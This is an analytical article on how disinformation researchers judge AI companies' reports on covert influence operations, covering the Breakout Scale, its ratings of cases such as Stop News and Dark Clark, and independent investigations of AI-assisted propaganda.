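# How disinformation researchers judge AI companies' reports on influence operations

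## The reports, the researchers who read them, and the Breakout Scale

An influence operation is a partly or wholly covert effort to sway public debate or political decisions. For example, a government agency may run news sites under a false name, or a marketing firm may post as ordinary voters for a client. Since the late 2010s, social media companies have published descriptions of the operations they remove. AI companies began doing so in 2024, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described operators who had used its models to write posts and invent personas. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in 2025.

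In a takedown report, an AI company describes the accounts it has banned, what their users did and who seems to be behind them. The report usually ends with a judgement of how much the operation achieved. Disinformation researchers have good reason to examine that judgement closely, because the company holds much of the evidence and also sells the product the operators used. OpenAI rates an operation's impact on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure that the investigator Ben Nimmo published in 2020, some years before he joined the company.

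### What an AI company can and cannot see

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) divides each case into actor, behavior, completions (what the model produced) and impact. The first three parts adapt the actor, behavior and content framework from the network-analysis company Graphika. OpenAI's later *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses a different format, with separate headings for what the operators did with AI and what they did without it. Some reports also list the operation's web domains, so that other investigators can look for the same people elsewhere.

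Most of what an AI company knows about an influence operation comes from a middle stage of the work. OpenAI found in 2024 that operators typically turned to ChatGPT after they had email addresses and social media accounts but before they had finished posts. The company can therefore read drafts and instructions that never reach the public. In one case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), users asked for posts in the voices of Americans, and those voices are all that readers of the finished posts would have seen. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through virtual private networks because OpenAI does not allow access from China.

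Some revealing prompts have little to do with publishing. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that Russian operatives had used the chatbot to write updates for their bosses. Refused requests also leave a record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in the Central African Republic who wanted text naming real individuals as militants so that the security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the operator used anonymous sources instead.

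Prompts can also be ambiguous. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI places a meaningful share of the activity it investigates in a "gray zone", because a request to translate a text or build a website looks much the same whether it comes from a propagandist or a shopkeeper. Once the text leaves the chatbot, the AI company has no more access to it than any other outsider. It can look up public posts, but it can't see who viewed them, and it may not find them if a platform has already deleted them.

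A social media platform, by contrast, can see which accounts log in from the same devices, who followed them and how far each post travelled, but it receives only the finished text. A 2024 case shows what AI companies and platforms can find by combining their evidence. Microsoft exposed a set of websites that it attributed to an Iranian operation called STORM-2035. OpenAI used that report to find the operators' ChatGPT accounts, and through them found content on X and Instagram that Microsoft had not connected to the sites. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian campaign it had known about since 2021, which nobody had publicly linked to STORM-2035 before.

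In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt, who used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues for the reports mainly on the grounds that AI companies have insight that platforms and governments may lack. She writes that AI companies should publish reports as routinely as social media companies came to do.

### The outside readers

The researchers best placed to judge the reports come from a small field. Graphika maps online networks for paying clients and publishes some of its investigations. In *Cheap Tricks*, its analysts Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) recall that researchers had expected AI to make operations more sophisticated, but the cases indicated faster production on a larger scale. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, works from public evidence such as posts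 and web registrations. The Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University in South Carolina studies deceptive accounts and sites. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, the security company Recorded Future lists Clemson among the groups that corroborated its account of CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) approaches the subject from AI policy, and as early as 2021 it tested how well GPT-3 could write disinformation.

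The Stanford Internet Observatory was for five years one of the most prominent of these groups. It analysed networks that Facebook and Twitter had removed and published its own findings. Republican members of Congress and conservative litigants accused it of helping the government to censor speech, and the legal costs mounted. In 2024, the year AI companies began to issue takedown reports, Stanford let most of the team go. The university denied that it was dismantling the observatory, but the election research the group was best known for ended. Its former research manager, Renée DiResta, is now at Georgetown, according to Lawfare.

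### How the Breakout Scale works

People who run influence operations find it hard to measure their results, and outsiders find it harder because they often do not know what the operators wanted. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, the summary of Nimmo's original paper, gives this as the reason for a scale that relies on data anyone can observe and check from the moment a post appears. An investigator can assign a category without measuring changes in behaviour, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) puts it, and can do so while the operation is still running.

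The investigator first asks whether the content has spread beyond the community where the operators first posted it, and whether it has spread beyond its first platform. Nimmo set out the full scheme, with examples, in an essay for Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022). He took the idea of numbered categories from the system for tropical storms.

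| Category | How far the content has gone | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that retweet only one another |
| 2 | Several platforms without leaving the first community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that put forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly unnoticed |
| 3 | Several platforms, and several communities on each | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
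| 4 | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | A celebrity, politician or major influencer amplifies it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the UK opposition, unveiling leaked papers that Secondary Infektion had planted |
| 6 | It causes a policy response or other concrete action, or poses a credible risk of doing so | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by the Indian Chronicles operation |

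Nimmo uses "community" to mean like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. A community can be any size, so a hyperpartisan page with thousands of followers stays in Category One if its posts reach only people who already agree with them. He counts newspapers and celebrities' public statements as "platforms", along with social media.

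Investigators use the two questions only for the lower half of the scale. From Category Four upwards, they look at who picked up the story. Nimmo ranks celebrities above the press because a politician who repeats a false story is likely to prompt coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star can spread it to people who never read the news. Category Six has changed slightly since 2020. The original summary included any operation that called for violence, but in the later essay Nimmo requires a specific threat from someone apparently able to carry it out.

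An operation need not move through the categories in order. Secondary Infektion spent years in Category Two, then went straight to Category Five when Corbyn held up its documents weeks before a general election. Nimmo therefore prefers to rate individual moments. His other example is Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network. One of its videos in November 2020 was a Category Two because only automated accounts shared it. Another was a Category Five because Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo rated the network as a whole a steady Two with occasional breakthroughs. When a takedown report gives an operation a single rating, readers may not know whether it describes the operation's usual impact or its peak.

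Nimmo says the scale measures only "potential impact". An operation can affect only the people who see its content, so reaching no one is a sign of failure, but reaching people does not prove success. To measure the actual effect on a country, researchers would need much larger data sets and would have to work after the event. He also warns that investigators usually have incomplete data and should change an operation's category when they get better evidence.

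### A rating that changed: "Stop News"

OpenAI did that with an operation it named "Stop News". It followed clues in a 2024 Meta report to a group of accounts in Russia whose activity looked like the work of a marketing company. The operators generated short comments for X and articles in English and French for websites posing as news outlets in Britain and Africa. They also wrote advertising copy for businesses around St Petersburg.

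OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) placed the operation in Category Three even though it had few followers. Most of its X accounts had fewer than a hundred, and Meta put the total following on Facebook and Instagram at 2,100, a figure OpenAI used because it could not verify the activity there. OpenAI chose the category because of "information partnerships" between the operation's fake British news sites and real organisations, including a church in Yorkshire and a school in Wales. Notices of the partnerships appeared on the organisations' own websites. OpenAI took this as some evidence that real people in different settings were dealing with the operation, though it acknowledged that it did not know how the partnerships had come about.

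The operators were back a year later, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) gives fuller numbers. The main Africa-focused X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and its most successful post had four retweets. The videos did better. A TikTok channel and a YouTube channel, each fronted by an AI-generated newsreader, had about 1,900 followers each. The TikTok channel's 56 videos got 5,855 likes, or about 105 each. The YouTube channel's 50 videos got about 255,000 views, an average of 5,100. The most popular video had 63,300 views and the least popular had 87. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the YouTube videos elsewhere or cited them in the press.

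OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two, mostly because of findings about the partnerships rather than the audience figures. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and open-source researchers had worked with the same material and found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the organisations' websites to add the notices without the administrators' knowledge. Without the partnerships, OpenAI had no remaining evidence that the operation had broken out into authentic communities.

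A quarter of a million views left the operation in Category Two, although a handful of web pages had been enough to put it in Category Three. The scale is designed to work this way, and there is a case for that because views are easy to fake. A Malaysian election platform that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 let its users set how many artificial views a target should receive, and someone had requested a million for the prime minister's account. But the episode also shows that an operation's category can depend on a single observation. OpenAI inferred a relationship from the notices, and outsiders discovered that there was none.

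### Operations that do not try to go viral

The Breakout Scale suits operations that seek a large audience. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a different kind, which Anthropic encountered in the spring of 2025. It was an influence-for-hire business, run commercially for paying clients, with more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. The operator gave each account a persona with its own political leanings, and used Claude to write replies and to decide when an account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. The clients had different political aims in several countries. Anthropic thought the narratives were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm a link to any state.

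None of the content went viral, and the operator had not been trying for that. The accounts promoted moderate views through sustained contact, and according to Anthropic they engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts. That figure may mostly count the people whom the fake accounts approached, and we can't tell from it how many answered or came to trust them. Because the operation ran on two platforms and reached many people, an investigator could argue for a rating of Two or Three, but neither would describe what the clients were paying for.

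Anthropic concluded that investigators needed measures built around "relationship building and community integration", to use in addition to the Breakout Scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, quotes that passage and proposes a framework. The framework would cover three things that the Breakout Scale leaves out: exchanges between one person and an AI system, the degree to which false personas have become part of a community, and the information that models themselves contain. It also aims to estimate uplift, or how much AI added to what the operators could have done without it. The paper applies the framework to cases where the Breakout Scale is of limited use, and reports that it measures them accurately. Choosing such cases is a reasonable way to demonstrate a gap, but a weak test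 of whether the framework would do better on typical operations. Anthropic still used the Breakout Scale to rate operations in its September 2026 report.

Anthropic put the Central African operation in Category Four because a local radio station broadcast its content daily and local news outlets carried it. But the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company, had reportedly created and funded the station. Nimmo's Category Four is for stories that break out into the mainstream press. A propagandist who owns a station can reach real listeners without persuading any editor to take the story, and the scale has no separate category for that.

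A category also rates the whole operation, including work done without AI, so it doesn't measure AI's contribution. OpenAI gave its first Category Five to a Russian front organisation in Latin America, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. But Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, pointed out that much of the research the organisation published was the original work of local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for.

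### Rival measures, and the case for a crude one

EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels non-profit, has its own Impact-Risk Index, which scores individual hoaxes. Its main difference from Nimmo's scale is that it takes into account views, shares and reactions, the language and format of a hoax, and whether habitual spreaders of falsehoods or undisclosed AI personas pass it on. Nimmo's scale leaves out most of these and uses the number of platforms and communities instead. The 63,300 views of the most-viewed Stop News video would count towards a score on the index but have no direct bearing on a Breakout category.

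EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compared six frameworks, including the organisation's own. Only the index and the Breakout Scale had clear instructions for scoring, and only the Breakout Scale counted distinct communities. All six involved some speculation, because it is hard to trace a change in the world back to a particular campaign. Most also did not clearly separate potential impact, which investigators infer from digital traces, from effective impact, meaning changes in what people think or do.

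*Maps Without Destinations* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026) defines influence as the difference between what people did after an operation and what they would probably have done without it. Under this definition, views and shares are context, not a measure of influence. A widely shared story may have no real influence, while an obscure one may matter if it reaches people already close to acting. The paper does not discuss Nimmo's Breakout Scale by name, but its point about obscure stories applies directly to the scale, because Nimmo treats lack of reach as a sign of failure.

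People who assess military influence work have made a similar complaint. The Information Professionals Association's *Twelve (Mis)Steps from Sober Assessments* criticizes two social media analysis firms for judging a campaign ineffective because it had few followers. The firms had a limited, nonrandom sample and no access to classified information about the campaign. People who assess such campaigns have some stake in believing that they work, but the point about samples is still valid. It also applies to AI companies that see only the part of an operation that passed through their own models.

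Hardly any research meets the stricter standard. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 papers on generative AI and found that only nine claimed to measure impact, all through one-off laboratory studies on limited topics. An investigator who has found a live operation cannot wait for a controlled comparison, and in the meantime journalists will ask whether democracy is in danger. Smith and colleagues warn that exaggerated findings lead to false alarms and bad policy. A shared scale, even a crude one, helps because investigators must support each rating with specific evidence, such as the newspaper that picked up the story for a Four or the minister who acted on it for a Six. Nimmo wants every published finding to include its category so that peers can check it and so that publicity does not give a failed operation the audience it lacked. OpenAI's first ratings, published in *Disrupting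 deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* in May 2024, gave little cause for alarm, as none of the five operations scored above Two.

The restraint works better against exaggeration than against understatement. A company whose product helped a propagandist has reason to prefer a low number, and the number will be low if the company has missed half of the operation's posts.

### Rating one's own employer's cases

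Nimmo now rates his employer's cases with his own scale. He has studied influence operations since 2014 and co-founded DFRLab. He published the scale while he was director of investigations at Graphika, from 2019 to 2021, and then led work on influence operations at Meta before moving to OpenAI. BABL AI's *OpenAI Report Warns of Growing Use of AI* (2024) names him as co-author, with Michael Flossman, of OpenAI's October 2024 report, which put Stop News in Category Three and every election-related operation in Category Two.

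Ties between researchers and the companies are not new. Brookings disclosed in 2020 that Nimmo had received data from Facebook for his wider research, and that Google, Facebook and Twitter gave money to Brookings. It said no donation had influenced the findings. The arrangement doesn't make the ratings wrong. Few people have more experience of the subject, and the criteria are public. Brandt, writing from outside the company, repeats OpenAI's rating of a fake Russian research institute, the low end of Category Three, without disputing it. The operation's reach was modest, but she thinks the institution its operators built, with its papers and borrowed experts, matters more, and the rating doesn't reflect that.

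The arrangement puts more weight on the evidence that accompanies a rating. OpenAI's 2024 report on Stop News named four of the operation's web domains and described the supposed partners well enough for readers to look them up. Because the notices were on public websites, VIGINUM and the open-source researchers could show that the partnerships were probably fictional. If OpenAI had based its Category Three rating on something visible only in ChatGPT prompts, they would have had nothing to check.

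## What the companies' own case reports show

OpenAI says it exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Few rated above Category Two (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026). The table shows some of the ratings.

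| Report | Operation | Category | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | None above 2 | Little authentic engagement |
| October 2024 | Stop News (Russia) | 3 (operations about elections: 2) | Apparent partnerships with British organisations |
| June 2025 | VAGue Focus | Low 2, public posts only | Several platforms, little sharing by real people |
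| October 2025 | Stop News again | 2 | Partnerships probably fictional |
| February 2026 | Fish Food (Russia) | High 3 | Wide spread on social media |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone (several countries) | Low 4 | Articles on Argentinian news sites |
| February 2026 | No Bell (Russia) | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute (Russia) | Low 3 | Several platforms, some signs of authentic audiences |
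| October 2026 | Dark Clark (Russia) | 5 | Reaction from a member of the European Parliament |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines (Iran) | 4 for articles, 2 for comments | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |

Johnson's article calls the October 2026 cases the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI had reported, but this overlooks the two Category Four operations from February. All four operations got stories into news outlets. OpenAI concluded from its 30 cases that operations which do this tend to reach further than those that depend on fake social media accounts. The Breakout Scale partly builds in this finding, because press coverage puts an operation in Category Four, so the audience figures in the reports are a better test of it.

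### Small audiences on social media

The people behind Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. Working from Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere, they used ChatGPT to write articles for Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets, and then comments on those articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the pages typically had a few hundred followers and that a typical post had fewer than ten reactions. Since most of the comments were replies to the operation's own articles, OpenAI thought the operators cared more about looking popular than about reaching an audience. A user in Pakistan with links to a for-hire business had instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day, which a contractor could do without reaching any readers.

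In the Fish Food case, OpenAI had an unusual chance to compare posts generated from the same prompt. A user connected with Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets at once, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. One tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. Another, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that the follower counts probably explained the difference in views better than the use of AI did.

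The comparison is small, and the tweets had different wording. The gap in views (roughly 2,600 to one) was also wider than the gap in followers (roughly 700 to one). But the same model wrote all six tweets, so AI authorship can't explain why one did so much better than another. The batch provides no evidence on whether a human writer would have done better still.

The result fits what Nimmo told reporters in May 2024, in remarks published by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. He said AI helped operators produce more text and translate it better but did not solve their main problem, distribution. Some operators try to get round this by taking over accounts that already have followers. VAGue Focus had an X account with 17,000 followers, but its owner had created it in 2014 under another name, tweeted for three days and then left it unused for almost a decade. OpenAI thought this pattern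 was typical of a compromised account and warned readers to treat the follower count with caution.

Low engagement can have other causes. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. When OpenAI searched for the campaign's hashtag, it found no YouTube video with more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108 views. But the user had written that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The campaign may have failed because the platforms acted quickly, and removing the accounts also removed some of the evidence.

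The same user described operations against Chinese dissidents, which often did not need a large audience. Operators said they had provoked one critic on X, Hui Bo, into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, but it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that searches returned impostor accounts instead of the real one. If the operators' claims are true, they succeeded by shrinking someone else's audience, which the Breakout Scale does not measure.

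### Invented experts and a copied think tank

No Bell had little success on Facebook but much more in the press. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. African news sites published its long articles, which praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. Many were under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, whose byline was on 53 articles online. He supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database. His photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg.

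This put No Bell in a higher category than Fish Food, even though Rybar's main Telegram channel had some 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI had seen no mainstream outlet pick up Fish Food's content. The difference in rating is hard to interpret without knowing why the African sites ran Godsin's articles. Their editors may have believed the fake expert was real, or the sites may have published whatever they were sent. OpenAI could not establish how the Trolling Stone articles got onto Argentinian sites either.

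Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that placed Spanish-language articles critical of the United States on Latin American news sites, sometimes by paying to run them as sponsored content. The same operation posted short comments on X. Nimmo said that OpenAI could not have connected the comments to the articles without seeing how the operators used AI. AI companies can add this kind of evidence to an investigation.

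The International Burke Institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, claimed to be based in Israel. It listed a roster of experts and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited one article by three migration researchers to an Australian professor of food science. Brandt found at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts on the roster, none of whom had heard of the institute. Fortune (2026) found people on the roster who had died before the institute existed, and told one living author that the site was using her name. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank.

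The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts that promoted the site and to create logos for a dozen Telegram channels, but not to write the articles. Although the channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, typical posts had few views, so OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three. A handful of real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI could not tell how they were related to the operators in Russia.

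### Dark Clark: from a school in Lima to the European Parliament

OpenAI named its first Category Five operation after "Mia Clark", a fake persona that Russian operators appear to have used to run the Social Research Center. The center claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the center paid local researchers and that OpenAI found more than 60 articles the center had published.

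The rating, however, came from a hoax. By their own account, the operators set up an email address in May 2026 that seemed to belong to Lima's regional education authority, and used it to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some people admire Bandera for leading a movement for Ukrainian independence, while others, especially in Poland, revile him because that movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent back photographs.

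Huo traced the story from the Peruvian outlet *Extra*, which reported that one such event had taken place at a school, to a Polish news report. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament reacted by suggesting a ban on entry for people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI observed that the hoax drew on existing tensions between Ukrainians and Poles, so the operators were not solely responsible for the politician's reaction.

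The politician's public response made this a Category Five. It fell short of a Six because a suggestion from one member of the European Parliament is not a policy response or other concrete action. The schools did take concrete action, but this doesn't make it a Six because they acted on what they took for an official order, before any story had spread, and the scale is meant to measure the effects of a spreading story.

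Some of the operation's other stories also gained attention. During anti-government protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off supplies to La Paz. The government denied it. In Ecuador, they circulated fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. Johnson treats the denials and fact-checks as signs that the stories had become too big to ignore. They are at least evidence that the stories had spread beyond the operators' own accounts, although officials can also deny a rumour early to stop it.

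ChatGPT played a modest part in this. The operators mainly used it to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. However, Antoniuk notes that they asked it for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

### Bogus Bylines: many articles, few reactions

The Iranian operation in the same report used AI much closer to publication. Its operators invented seven journalists, polished long articles with ChatGPT and drafted emails to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles, published between July 2025 and October 2026 in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran.

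At least 21 articles appeared in Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, under four of the invented names, according to an NBC News count that Huo cites. The outlet has since taken down the author pages. Another persona posted on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, but only in its community section, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before they appear. That post is therefore much weaker evidence of a breakout into the press than the 21 articles.

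The articles often drew few comments, even though one of the outlets had nearly two million followers on Facebook. The operation's separate batches of social media comments, in English and Persian, got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI sensibly rated the two activities separately, giving the articles a Four and the comments a Two.

The case shows how widely reach and engagement can differ. A news outlet can reach people who would never see a fake account, but its follower count is only an upper bound on an article's potential audience, since most followers will not see any given article. Engagement figures miss people who read and believe an article without clicking on anything. Page-view figures from the outlets would be more informative than either number.

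Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson, thought AI had helped the Iranian operation more than the Russian one. He told Huo that the Russians were looking for a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that the shortcut helped get them caught. For the Iranians, he thought AI was valuable "above and beyond just being a shortcut", because it gave them English that read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He said they would have struggled to produce such English a few years ago.

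OpenAI put more weight on continuity, saying that both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Linvill's view of the Iranian case is plausible, since an editor is likely to notice clumsy English in a pitch. But it depends on what would have happened without the model, which OpenAI's case report can't establish. A small outlet in need of copy might have corrected the English itself.

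### Two researchers' verdict on the first report

Josh Goldstein of CSET and Renée DiResta, then at Stanford, wrote a useful early response, *Propagandists are using AI too* (2024), in *MIT Technology Review*. They praised OpenAI for giving impact so much prominence in its first report. They worried that exaggerated accounts of disinformation could lead voters to see trolls behind every post, or to believe that a badly run campaign had swung an election merely because it existed.

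They were just as wary of complacency. As an example, they cited a network Meta had removed, which seemed to have links to a political party in Bangladesh and had 3.4 million followers across 98 pages. They expected it to get little attention because no adversary of the United States was behind it. If companies stopped looking for such networks, they argued, the networks would have time to build an audience.

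Goldstein and DiResta mainly asked AI companies for data. Outsiders can learn only so much from a company's description of an operation, and Goldstein and DiResta did not think the public should have to take powerful platforms at their word. Twitter used to release sets of posts from state-linked accounts, and Meta gave researchers an archive of material from networks it had removed. They wanted AI companies to do something similar. Outsiders later used public evidence to correct the Stop News rating, which supports the case for sharing data. In October 2026 OpenAI still did not name the outlets that had published the Iranian articles, and the public learned about Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos from journalists.

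### Boastful operators and missing ones

Much of the evidence in these reports comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. An operator writing to a superior wants the campaign to sound successful, and Chinese users described in OpenAI's June 2026 report asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports. The Dark Clark operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned readers not to accept their claims at face value.

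Some operators' claims are hard to verify. Lautman notes that the Dark Clark operators claimed credit for a fabricated story about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had previously linked that story to Politology, a Russian influence network. OpenAI could not determine whether the operators belonged to Politology or were taking credit for its work. OpenAI usually checks such claims by looking for public traces of what an operator describes, as it did with the Peruvian hoax and the hashtag against Takaichi. This works well for news stories and public posts, but much less well for private emails or complaints to a platform.

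The reports are also limited because a company sees only its own users. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, argues that serious operators will run models on their own computers and so never appear in takedown reports. If he is right, the reports overrepresent careless or poorly equipped operators, and the low ratings reflect which operators get caught.

The Chinese case from February 2026 partly bears him out. The user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The public posts that OpenAI found did not seem to come from its own models. OpenAI still learned about the operation because someone involved used ChatGPT for paperwork, so running a local model hides an operator only if everyone involved uses nothing else.

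Companies can also fill some of the gaps by comparing cases. In October 2024, OpenAI described an operation called A2Z. A year later, it linked the actor behind A2Z to the influence-for-hire business with more than 100 personas, which Anthropic had exposed in the meantime. OpenAI could make the link because the actor had moved between two companies that both publish takedown reports. If the actor had moved to a model on a private computer instead, Anthropic would have had nothing to report.

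## What independent investigations and experiments show

Researchers outside the AI companies mostly agree with them that fake social media accounts now post a lot of AI-generated material and get little response from real people. The clearest exception is Storm-1516, a Russian operation whose fabricated stories get millions of views. In experiments, AI-written propaganda sways many of the people who read it, so poor writing is probably not the main reason most operations fail.

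### What outsiders can still check

Investigators had more data when Nimmo published his scale in 2020 than they have now. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023. A year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with a library for approved researchers. TikTok still regularly publishes accounts of the covert operations it removes, and a spokesperson cited in WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* said it does so every month.

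The European Union's Digital Services Act has reopened some access by giving researchers a right to certain data from large platforms. A Berlin court ordered X to honour that right for Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit studying the Hungarian elections. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update 03/03/2026* (2026) treats the ruling as confirmation that civil society groups can enforce the right in national courts. The right does not cover what a propagandist typed into a chatbot. AI companies quote some of those conversations in their reports but do not publish the rest, despite Goldstein and DiResta's call for data.

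Most investigators start from a suspicious account and work outwards, so they learn little about how much of an ordinary user's feed comes from such accounts. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) instead uses random samples of posts. For each of six platforms in four European countries, the group drew 500 posts from October 2025, giving widely viewed posts a greater chance of selection, and professional fact-checkers assessed them. This design can estimate how much misinformation people see, including the AI-generated kind, but it can't identify who was covertly behind a post.

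### Nine operations with few real readers

Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* is the broadest outside review. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy compared nine operations that used AI, drawing on their own research and that of others.

| Operation | Evidence of AI use | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Doppelgänger (Russia) | AI-generated content, with no detail on how researchers identified it | Little beyond pro-Kremlin communities |
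| CopyCop (Russia) | Prompts left in articles and headlines | Minimal |
| Spamouflage (China) | Artificial news presenters and profile pictures | Not given |
| Falsos Amigos (China) | A prompt for the image generator DALL-E in a site's source code | Not given |
| Shadow Play (pro-China) | AI voiceovers and thumbnails on YouTube | 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but little organic engagement |
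| Sneer Review (China) | OpenAI's own report, plus comments and cartoons that looked AI-generated | Only artificial amplification |
| Operation Overload (pro-Russia) | Synthetic voices in videos impersonating officials | Little outside its own circle |
| Operation Undercut (pro-Russia) | AI-generated images and altered videos | Only from the network and its amplifiers |
| Celebrity impersonations (pro-India) | Voices that did not match the celebrities | Rising views without likes or comments |

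Only Shadow Play has figures, so readers must rely on the analysts' descriptions of the other operations. The sample also over-represents clumsy operators, because analysts identify operations by prompts left in headlines. Two Six Technologies trained software to find inauthentic pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X. Its *More Sophistication, Less Slop* takes a different view of quality, arguing that operators are adapting their posts to stand out from the mass of low-quality AI content.

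Sadek said in *Some of the largest online propaganda campaigns are using 'AI slop'*, an NBC News article, that the vast majority of the campaigns' posts on Western platforms got little or no attention, just as before the operators started using AI.

She was talking about the campaigns, not about AI companies' reports on them. Graphika's and DFRLab's staff appear to have made no public statement on how good those reports are. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy did use one of the reports as a lead. After OpenAI exposed Sneer Review, Graphika found X accounts using the same method to post for and against China, and in support of Russia, the Iranian opposition and India's ruling party. They inferred that a commercial firm was probably serving several clients. This adds to OpenAI's account but is not a fully independent check on it.

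DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) describes a different part of Spamouflage, in which 90 Facebook profiles and 13 Instagram accounts posted AI-generated images attacking the exile government before the April 2026 elections. Other fake profiles shared one post more than 300 times, but no real user responded to it. A post in a Tibetan Facebook group did start a discussion. Some of the same profiles had run a similar campaign in 2022 with cruder pictures, probably because they lacked AI tools, according to DFRLab. The pictures had improved by 2026, but the operators still posted from ordinary profiles with few connections, which DFRLab suggests is a reason for the lack of response.

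Graphika had written about the Tibetan elections about seven weeks earlier. Its *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* (2026) describes Spamouflage articles in English and Tibetan on Tumblr, and 103 X accounts posting AI-generated cartoons of candidates. It calls AI "an essential part of the toolkit" there and in votes in Bangladesh and Colombia. The evidence for Colombia is weaker than that phrase suggests. Graphika found 176 accounts posting links about once a minute, with fragments of computer code in the text, and reasoned that AI makes such scripts easier to write. The post gives no engagement figures for any of the three votes and ends with an invitation to book a demonstration of Graphika's monitoring service.

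### Operations with millions of views

AI-generated political content can find an audience. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) identified 26 channels that mixed real news with invented events, such as the complete destruction of a Ukrainian port. Some signs of AI use were obvious. At least one channel had published a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in its video descriptions, and five used artificial newsreaders. Together, the channels had almost two million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, and some videos had millions of views each.

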